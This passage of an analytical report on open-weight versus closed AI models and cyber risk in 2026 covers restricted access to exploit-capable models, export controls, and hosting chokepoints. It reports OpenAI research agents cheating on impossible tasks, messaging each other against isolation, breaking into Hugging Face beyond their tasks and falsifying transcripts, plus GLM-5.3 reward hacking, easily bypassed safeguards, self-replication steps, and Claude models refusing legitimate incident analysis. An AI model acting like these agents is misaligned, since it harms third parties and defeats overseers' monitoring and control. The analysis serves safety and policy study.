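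How much ability a lag of a given length represents depends on the speed of progress. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at 4.4 months, using data from the evaluation organisation METR on the length of task that models can complete half the time. For closed models, that length was doubling every 5.5 months. The leading closed model could therefore handle tasks

2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

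times as long as the best open model could. If the doubling time fell to 2.2 months and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would be 4. Closed models would then have a much larger advantage over open ones, which would help anyone using them for defence. But people would still have only 4.4 months to prepare for each new capability, and each month would bring more that they had to prepare for.

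## Claude Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 and what restricted access achieved

If open models gain each capability several months after closed ones, keeping a model closed helps only if people use those months to prepare. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced a model that could build sophisticated exploits on its own. Exploits are programs that use a flaw in software to make the software do what an attacker wants. Anthropic let only chosen defenders use the model, but by the end of August anyone could download one with much of the same ability.

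### Who could use Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not put it on sale (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Earlier models could find flaws but seldom exploit them. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had found flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, but when Anthropic asked it to exploit them, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment.

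Anthropic had not trained the model for security work. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, its security skills came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. Filtering a few subjects out of the training data would hardly have prevented them.

Anthropic gave defenders access through Project Glasswing. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic offered them $100 million worth of free use and donated $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. The company favoured organisations whose software many others depend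 on. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

### What the partners found and fixed

After one month the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

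Anthropic gave no total for how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed. It did count fixes in its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects:

| Stage, as of 22 May | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by Anthropic or outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 530 |
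| Patched | 75 |

(The 530 include 175 that Anthropic passed on unchecked because maintainers preferred to get them that way.)

Maintainers had therefore patched 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Across all severities, they had patched 6% (97 of 1,596), according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

These figures are early, and the true number of fixes was probably somewhat higher because some projects patch flaws without announcing it. But Anthropic also described a bottleneck, since someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, write a report and design a fix. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, were already dealing with many poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

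Companies that fix their own code can move faster. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. This suggests that having people ready to write and check fixes mattered at least as much as having the best model.

### How GLM-5.3 reached the public

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on Friday 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported Z.ai's warning that the model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws. For that reason, the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. In the meantime, Z.ai sold access to the model on its own servers and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments.

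According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, also from DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai built GLM-5.3 by further training GLM-5.2, partly by rewarding it for finding flaws in simulated workspaces. The model's skill at building exploits then grew more than Z.ai had intended. A program can check the results, as with R1's mathematics, so Z.ai could train this skill without copying Mythos Preview. Another team with similar training tasks could have done the same, because GLM-5.2's weights were already public.

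The GLM-5.3 weights came out around 28 August. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) cites NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, for a release two weeks after the announcement. NIST gave only that interval, so the date could be off by a day or two. The article appeared on 22 October and its headline suggests that the release had only just happened, but CAISI had already assessed GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model by 17 September.

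Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai said it had added several layers of protection, including systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. They quote one observer who took the launch as a sign that Chinese developers are getting more sophisticated at managing the risks of open weights. Of these protections, however, only the training is part of the weights, and users can undo it. The two-week delay was more than most open developers had offered, but it is only about as long as maintainers needed to patch one serious flaw, which leaves users no time to install the fix.

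### How close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos Preview

Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for restricting models of this kind, so its results need independent confirmation.

One test was ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that the British and American institutes had also used to test Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, EconoTimes reports. The difference could easily be due to chance. On a separate set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%.

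Japan's AI Safety Institute ran ExploitBench independently and published its results on 30 October, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). At first GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, below GLM-5.2's 2.80. The logs showed that it had never submitted anything to the grading tool on 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute then changed three settings that control how the testing software handles the model's reasoning, including whether the model gets its own earlier reasoning back. GLM-5.3 then averaged 8.34 points, compared with 3.37 for GLM-5.2 and 5.22 for Claude Opus 4.8, so the first run had greatly understated its ability to write attack code.

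Given one attempt at each of the 41 flaws, GLM-5.3 exploited 7 (17%) to run code of its choice. Anthropic reported 12%, so it does not appear to have exaggerated. The run cost an estimated $679, or about $17 per flaw.

These results also make an argument from August out of date. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested that the alarm about open models might exceed the threat, because Kimi K3 had failed to run code on any of the 41 flaws. By October, the best open model no longer failed on all of them.

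The tests have limits. They ran V8 by itself, without the sandbox that protects the rest of the computer in a real browser. The flaws were also public, so a model may have seen solutions in training. The security company Irregular checked for this problem in a separate test, in which GLM-5.3 had to find flaws testers had planted in open-source code. Memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

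GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, but not its equal at hacking in general. In September, CAISI assessed it as the best open model for hacking, but about four months behind the leading American models. It also ranks below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, while the newer Claude Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Epoch AI considers Mythos 5 only modestly better than Mythos Preview at hacking. Anthropic had earlier found that Mythos Preview could run code of its choice on 21 of the 41 flaws, though that count combines successes from two versions of the test. GLM-5.3 was probably somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview even at exploits, but close enough to be useful to the same people.

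The models differed more in their safeguards. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Irregular's results support the finding about GLM-5.3, which refused none of the 13 simulated attacks it was asked to carry out.

### The Firefox study

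A head start helps defenders only if their fixes reach users before attackers learn of the flaws, and a fix can show attackers where to look. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so anyone can read a security fix before users receive it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, call this delay the patch gap. They and colleagues at Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit it.

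The team imitated an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. They tested all six versions of Firefox that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information available when each came out. For each version, GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would read a file from the computer of anyone who opened it. It succeeded against all six. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and computing cost about $1,000 per version.

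The low cost per version excludes the groundwork. The team spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including building a realistic offline environment, and a real attacker would have to pay for some of that. It also spent around $100,000 on Chrome without success. The attacks on the newest Firefox versions also depended on a second flaw that nobody had published. The team reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so the same attack should now be harder.

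The team described the task as a security exercise. Neither the model nor any company hosting it, including Z.ai, refused the task or stopped the experiment. The team was using the companies' servers, where someone could at least have noticed and intervened.

Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them faster. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but that may still be too slow. If fixes became public at random times and each went into the next weekly update, about five in seven would be public for more than two days before the update came out, and users would still have to install it. Closed software is also vulnerable, because Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work out what a Windows update fixed from the compiled program.

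Project Glasswing led to many more public patches and, as a side effect, gave anyone whose model can read them more clues to vulnerabilities that remain exploitable during the patch gap.

### What defenders gained from 143 days

The first partners, roughly 50 of them, had access for the full 143 days from 7 April to 28 August, or about four and three-quarter months. The 150 organisations added on 2 June had access for at most 87 days. Other defenders had to use weaker models or whatever else was on sale.

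The software industry normally allows 90 days between reporting a flaw and publishing its details. Maintainers had the full 90 days before GLM-5.3's weights came out only for flaws reported by 30 May. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws by then, but another 827 confirmed flaws were still waiting to be reported on 22 May, and it expected the number of serious open-source flaws to reach about 3,900. Even if Anthropic had made all 530 reports in the 45 days since the April announcement, reporting 3,900 flaws at that pace would have taken eleven months. Anthropic could have reported faster, but some maintainers were asking it to slow down.

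Anthropic had also hoped for more time. In June it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3 less than three months later. One early release does not refute a forecast about many companies, but anyone who had planned on six months had only about half that time.

The restriction on Mythos Preview also doesn't account for the whole 143 days. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April too, and Epoch AI notes sceptics' point that it was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. On Epoch AI's own index, GPT-5.5 is about level with GLM-5.3. An attacker who could get around OpenAI's safeguards might therefore have had comparable help since the spring. Because open models lagged behind closed ones, this capability stayed on company servers, where companies could ban users. Anthropic's restriction also gave defenders a very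 strong model without selling it to attackers.

### Arguments over restricting access

The argument for restricting access is that defenders who find a flaw first can fix it for every user before attackers can exploit it unnoticed. If both get the same model on the same day, attackers have the easier job, because an exploit works as soon as it is ready, while a patch works only after people install it. Giving defenders access first makes up for some of this disadvantage. Mozilla is well placed to use a head start because it has its own programmers and can send updates directly to users.

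Fixes reach much other software slowly. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that runs on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker convincingly fake a bank's website. The library now has a fix, but each device remains vulnerable until someone updates it. SecureWorld's *Alert* quotes a warning that cheap open models are most dangerous to equipment such as old security cameras, door controls and heating systems, which owners often lose track of and seldom patch. A few more months of restricted access would do little to protect equipment that nobody updates.

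Most defenders also had no access. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. If the number is 200,000, Project Glasswing reached about one in a thousand of them. That fraction understates the project's effect, because a fix in widely used software protects everyone who installs it. But a hospital that writes some of its own software could not use Mythos Preview to check that code unless it was a partner. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it argued that smaller security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too.

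Open models help such defenders. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, some of them about 40 years old. Fasano and colleagues accept that defenders benefit. Unlike an attacker, however, a defender who gets GLM-5.3 still needs people to write and distribute the fixes, and Project Glasswing had already shown that such people were in short supply.

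Another objection is that Mythos Preview added less than Anthropic suggested. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) pointed out in June that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without it, and that the security company Aisle claimed to outperform it in several tests. This is a good point about finding flaws but a weaker one about exploiting them, which Mythos Preview had done 181 times and its predecessor twice.

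The disagreement is about whether defenders can fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them once both have the model. Ament and colleagues decline to say whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall. The evidence from 2026 favours restriction for software whose makers can find flaws, fix them and distribute the patches within a few months, but a delay of 143 days makes little difference for software that takes years to update.

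### Real attacks with open models

These results all come from tests, and much less is known about real attacks. According to 日本時事新聞, Japan's AI Safety Institute cites reports of attackers who took over other people's cloud accounts and ran open-weight models there. The article does not name the models. So attackers do use open models. A large model's need for a server is also a weaker barrier than it looks, because the server's owner may not notice that an attacker is using a customer's account.

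Whether anyone has used GLM-5.3 in a real attack is not established. Anthropic's evaluations ran in isolated environments and measured performance, not misuse.

Such attacks would also be hard to count. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* refers to two cases in which Anthropic documented attackers using AI to carry out much of a break-in. Anthropic could investigate because the attackers were using its servers. With a self-hosted model, victims may find traces of the attack but no record of which model helped. Saxe argues that this privacy makes open models more important to criminals than Mythos. A fairly good model that helps with many steps unobserved may be more useful to most criminal groups than a better one monitored by its developer, because no single very difficult step is holding them back.

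### Preparing for a misaligned system

Project Glasswing's partners knew how to use their time, because software flaws can be found, patched and checked. Some of that work would also help against a misaligned AI, because a system trying to break into servers and copy itself would have fewer ways in, whether or not a person had told it to.

Most of this reasoning does not apply to misalignment, though. A flaw in Firefox is the same flaw whichever model is used to exploit it, so a patch that defenders wrote with Mythos Preview also protects against attacks using GLM-5.3. But a hidden goal is specific to one model. If researchers spent 143 days studying Mythos Preview and found that it was misaligned, they would still not know whether GLM-5.3, which a different company trained differently, had the same problem. They might develop better methods for detecting or correcting hidden goals, and those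 methods could work on other models, but 143 days might be far too short for that.

Limiting access to trustworthy users also does not protect against a misaligned model. Anthropic's restriction kept Mythos Preview away from people who might misuse it, but many partners were using it to write patches for their own software. If the model had been misaligned, it could have put new flaws into code that millions of people rely on.

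## Two closed systems stopped in mid-2026, and what would differ for an open one

A closed developer can still switch a model off when restricting access is not enough. Two American companies did so in the summer of 2026. Anthropic withdrew two models after the US government ordered it to restrict them, and OpenAI shut down a research model that had broken into another company's systems. Both companies could do this because they had not published the models' weights. If they had, anyone who had downloaded the weights could have kept running the models.

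### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong filters against hacking requests and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners.

At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Late that evening, Amazon's cloud business said Anthropic had asked it to cut off "all users in all regions",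 as The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reports. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Access returned in stages, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sets out:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | Commerce issues the order, and Anthropic switches both models off |
| 26 June | Commerce lets a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
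| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Fable 5 was on sale for three days, then unavailable for almost three weeks. Its users had only been able to reach it through someone else's server, so they had no copy to keep using. When Microsoft tried to withdraw WizardLM-2 within hours of its release, other people had already downloaded the files.

The order also exposed a weakness in access restriction. Commerce had asked Anthropic to exclude some users, but Anthropic did not know which users those were, so it had to exclude all of them.

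### The reasons and the fix

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later tested weaker models and found that several could identify the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot AI, a company that usually publishes its models' weights. If Anthropic is right, the order took away an ability that people could easily get elsewhere, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion.

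A senior official gave a different account in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, blaming Anthropic's response to the problem. Officials also reportedly feared that a China-linked group might reach Mythos 5's abilities through the flaw, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* cautions that these reports rest on anonymous sources. Others suspected the government was targeting Anthropic, because the Department of War had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes.

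Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear what, if anything, Anthropic had changed to keep foreigners out.

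The filter runs on Anthropic's side, so it covered every user as soon as the model became available again. No fix for a downloaded model can cover every user at once.

### The disputed legal basis

Commerce's power to issue the order was doubtful. The department gave two grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

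Mayer Brown finds both uses novel. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests legislators thought the department lacked that authority. The military-intelligence rule is also limited to particular countries, while the order applied to every foreigner. One customer, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

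Withdrawal worked in this case on the day of the order. But the developer did not choose to withdraw the model, and customers lost it before the government had publicly explained why. Anyone outside the United States who depended on Fable 5 learned that the US government could take it away on a Friday evening. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 four days later, and no government can switch off the copies that people have downloaded. For many users that is a good reason to prefer an open model, even a weaker one.

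### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's models acted on their own, which nobody had accused Anthropic's models of doing. In early July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. The two involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and a more capable research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The research model took most of the actions that followed. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do, and ran them in a sandbox without direct internet access.

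Two researchers from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes tens of thousands of agents, each a separate run of a model working on its own task. Mistakes in the test made some tasks impossible, and agents given one of these often looked for a way to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked. They joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

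The agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems from 11 to 13 July. They took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the public models on its site. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its account of the attack, said that whenever the agents issued a destructive cloud command, they used a setting that only simulates the result.

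OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents all at once. That may be true, but companies that give agents thousands of long tasks will sometimes set an impossible one by accident. The models had been told to hack only within the test, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, so this was misbehaviour rather than misuse in the sense used at the start.

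### Who noticed, and who stopped it

OpenAI had two early warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the research environment. Staff traced it to the hacking test, and the on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July a second alert led OpenAI to take a compromised internal service offline and repair it. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet the next day.

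Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in, when the language models it uses to sort security alerts picked out a pattern that pointed to an intruder. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company cut off the agents' access on 13 July, about two and a half days after they had entered its systems. Many of the agents had already stopped on 12 July because their runs had ended, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not determine.

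OpenAI received another alert on 19 July and began stopping the tests five and a half hours later. The next day it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, contacted the company and realised that its own models were responsible. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the July alert, but Hugging Face had ended the attack six days before it. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) wrote that if OpenAI had been fully unaware of what its agents were doing, its ability to monitor them was in doubt.

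OpenAI first tried to stop the agents almost twelve days after they first reached the internet, and it needed another ten days to finish. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the research model's family, but it found one more version still running and stopped that on 29 July. Shutting down a model does not undo what it has already done to the computers around it. On 19 July, agents using a different internal model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to part of OpenAI's systems.

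A closed developer can therefore have all the controls and still fail to use them for almost two weeks. But once OpenAI understood the problem, it was able to solve it by stopping the model and others derived from it, encrypting the weights and restricting access to them.

### What each company could see

The two companies held very different evidence. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions, from which it reconstructed what the intruder had done on its systems. But in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days after the attack ended, the company wrote that it did not know whether the agents ran on a hosted model that someone had tricked or on an open-weight one.

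OpenAI had the agents' reasoning, and it gave the outside investigators about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. These records show why agents joined the attack, which ones organised it, and that they knew they were going beyond their tasks. A victim's logs contain almost none of this information, and without it nobody could tell whether a person had ordered the attack.

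Even the owner's evidence had gaps. The agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, though only on a small scale. The material was also so long that Wijk and colleagues had to use AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read much of it.

### Why Hugging Face used GLM-5.2

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. This required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the models "refused a large part of that work", Forlini reports. Their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Because it ran the model on its own hardware, it also avoided sending the logs, and the credentials in them, to another company.

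This is real evidence for open models, but GLM-5.2 was useful partly because it refuses so little, which also helps attackers. The safety non-profit SaferAI gave it offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, and it refused none. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not complete the hacking tests, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

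Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stopped this attack could stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls that overstated, because a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Hugging Face is also unusual in having AI engineers and spare servers ready when an attack begins.

Closed developers can partly address this by approving defenders in advance and relaxing the safeguards for them. OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme after the incident. If Hugging Face had already had this access, it might not have needed GLM-5.2, but it would still have had to send its credentials to another company, possibly OpenAI, whose models were attacking it. Hugging Face wrote that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised having a capable model ready to run in-house before an emergency.

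### If the model had been open

Now suppose that the research model had been an open-weight one and that an ordinary company had been running it on rented servers.

If the model had been open-weight, Hugging Face would have noticed the break-in just as soon, because its detection did not depend on OpenAI. The model's developer would have noticed nothing, and any records of the agents' reasoning would have been with the company running them. OpenAI missed the attack while it was happening, despite having a security team and monitoring tools, so a smaller company would probably have taken longer to notice. A criminal running the same model would have had no reason to look or to tell anyone.

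Hugging Face could still have cut the agents off from its own systems. To stop them altogether, someone would have had to find the company running them or the firm renting it servers. This was fairly easy in the real case because one of OpenAI's server names appeared in Hugging Face's records and OpenAI got in touch. An attacker who used a stolen account and stayed silent would be much harder to trace.

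*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran responded to the incident by introducing the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems, but the developer of an open model could throttle only the copies on its own servers.

The most important difference is that OpenAI could make sure nobody ran the research model again. If the weights had been public, shutting down one group of agents would have left everyone else with copies of the same model, which would be liable to cheat in the same way when given an impossible task. The developer could publish a warning and a better version, and careful users would switch to it.

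Careful users can also do a lot to prevent such an incident. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the systems around it. OpenAI found that the rate of attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions used for ChatGPT. Its automatic reviewer, which checks what agents do, would also have flagged many of the dangerous actions. All of these protections are separate from the model's weights. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including the permissions an agent receives and the sandbox it runs in. A hospital or a bank can build such a system around an open model, but whoever runs each copy decides whether to do so.

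Openness played no part in the real incident, because the model was secret and more capable than any model people could download. Outsiders could not study its behavior before July, though its developer had records of agents leaving each other messages since May. If outside researchers had been able to test the model, one of them might have found the problem first.

### GLM-5.3's broken instructions

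There is some evidence of a related tendency in an open model, GLM-5.3. In October 2026, the security company Irregular tested whether the model follows restrictions by explicitly telling it not to output code it remembered from training. Pogorelec reports that the model repeatedly reproduced such code word for word and used it to reach the right answers. Irregular calls this reward hacking, which means scoring well by breaking the rules of the task.

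OpenAI's agents similarly broke the rules of a test to pass it, but on a far larger scale. The comparison is limited, because GLM-5.3 broke a rule about quoting, harmed nobody and may not have been able to tell remembered code from code it had worked out. A model that ignores one restriction to get a right answer might still respect a more serious one. But GLM-5.3 is also one of the best open models at building attacks, and Irregular warns that misaligned behaviour calls for more caution in a model with such skills.

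Irregular advises organisations to test how well a model follows restrictions before giving it more freedom, and to monitor its reasoning as well as its results. It also warns developers that rewarding such answers in training could strengthen the habit. Z.ai can act on that warning in its next model, but not in the copies of GLM-5.3 that people already have.

### Whether a model could keep itself running

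In all these cases, a person or company was running the model and could have turned it off. A model that could copy itself to new hardware and keep the copies running would remove that last control.

In 2025 the evidence suggested that models could do parts of self-replication but not the whole. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, divided the job into getting resources, obtaining the weights, setting up a copy on new hardware and keeping it running. The best of the five models tested succeeded at many of the individual tasks, but the models had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. The team concluded that none of the five posed a credible threat of replicating itself, but that they were improving quickly.

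Those models are now well out of date. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents found other people's credentials, used outside accounts for storage and as a base for their attack, and created administrator accounts for later use. Several of these steps resemble the separate tasks in *RepliBench*. The published reports describe the agents taking data, code and credentials, but not their own weights, and their activity died down as OpenAI's runs ended. This doesn't show that they couldn't copy themselves, because they were trying to pass a test and a copy elsewhere would not have helped.

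For an open model, one of the four parts is already done because its weights are public, though it would still need somewhere to run. A closed model with 1.4 terabytes of weights would have to move them past its developer's security. That transfer would be about 1,900 times the size of a private dataset that the agents brought back from Hugging Face, so it should be easier to spot.

### Hardware and the firms that rent it out

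The memory a model needs depends on how many weights it has and how precisely each one is stored. Take a model with 2.8 trillion weights, more than three times as many as Muse Spark Open, and store each weight in 4 bits, or half a byte:

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

Ten AI chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, such as Nvidia's H200, could hold the weights but would leave only 10 gigabytes for the text the model is working on. Since servers usually hold eight chips each, an operator would probably use two servers, with 16 chips in total. At $2 per chip per hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for an older chip, this would cost $32 an hour, or about $280,000 a year.

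Smaller models need much less. The table uses 4 bits per weight throughout, and takes the size of GLM-5.2 from Forkast:

| Number of weights | Memory for the weights | 141-gigabyte chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 10 |
| 744 billion (GLM-5.2) | 372 GB | 3 |
| 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 1, or a good gaming graphics card |

Few people own ten such chips, and most who want to run the largest models have to rent them. Hosting firms therefore keep some control after a model's weights are published. They can check who a customer is, refuse service, and shut the model down when a victim complains. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a model's release, but only at the right chokepoints, and hosting is an obvious candidate. The identity checks that stopped the models in *RepliBench*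 are a similar control.

But hosting firms are poor monitors. A firm that rents out bare servers can see how hard the chips are working but usually not what the model on them is doing. Attackers have already run open models on hijacked cloud accounts, and no hosting company objected to the Firefox study. A customer refused by one firm can also try another in a different country, so the control is only as good as the least careful firm with enough chips.

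The number of chips does not strictly limit the number of agents either, because one set of chips can serve many agents at once. But it does limit the number of places where a large model can run, which makes copies of the model easier to find.

Hosting firms have no control over the smallest models. A 27-billion-weight model fits on a gaming computer, and criminals have long known how to take over home computers in large numbers. Such a model is much weaker than the largest ones. But if small models keep catching up with the frontier within about a year, people will be able to run a future equivalent of Fable 5 at home, where neither Anthropic nor the Commerce Department could switch it off.

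## China's draft export controls and other legal limits on release

Although governments cannot switch off models that people run at home, they can stop companies in their territory from publishing the weights. China's government has more of this power than any other because most of the leading open models come from a few Chinese firms. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published draft export controls that would require those firms to get a licence before releasing their strongest models.

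### Which models would need a licence

The draft would revise an existing catalogue of controlled technologies. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation of the version now in force, lists technologies that companies may not export and a much longer set that they may export only under restrictions. The ministries want to add 40 technologies, of which 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. Of the 40, they would ban exports of 14 and restrict exports of 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

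Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) quotes the thresholds in the draft. A company would need a licence to export an AI model that meets any one of three tests:

- training it took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion weights;
- it ranks among the world's ten best on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

The restricted list also includes advanced agent systems, the design of AI chips and the technology behind clusters of more than 10,000 chips. The ministries would ban exports of models trained on what China calls its core data. They would also ban exports of agents built for national defence or critical infrastructure, Chan (2026) reports in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*. Two more of the 23 items, both related to hacking, cover AI that generates and mutates malicious code and AI that helps people find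 software flaws.

The three tests would catch some models more reliably than others. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, is over the size limit, as is Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, according to Chan. GLM-5.3 is better at hacking than Kimi K3 but presumably has only about 744 billion weights, because Z.ai built it from GLM-5.2, which has that many. The computing test would probably miss it too. At 6 operations per weight per token, a model that uses 50 billion weights for each token would have to train on about 330 trillion tokens, more than twenty times as many as DeepSeek used for V3-Base, to reach 10²⁶ operations.

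A model like GLM-5.3 would therefore need a licence only if it ranked in the top ten or fell under one of the hacking items. Because the ranking is relative, a smaller Chinese model would not need a licence under that test if ten foreign models were better, however dangerous it was. As the leading models improve, Chinese firms could publish increasingly capable models without needing a licence under the ranking test. A marginal-risk rule with no absolute limit has the same weakness.

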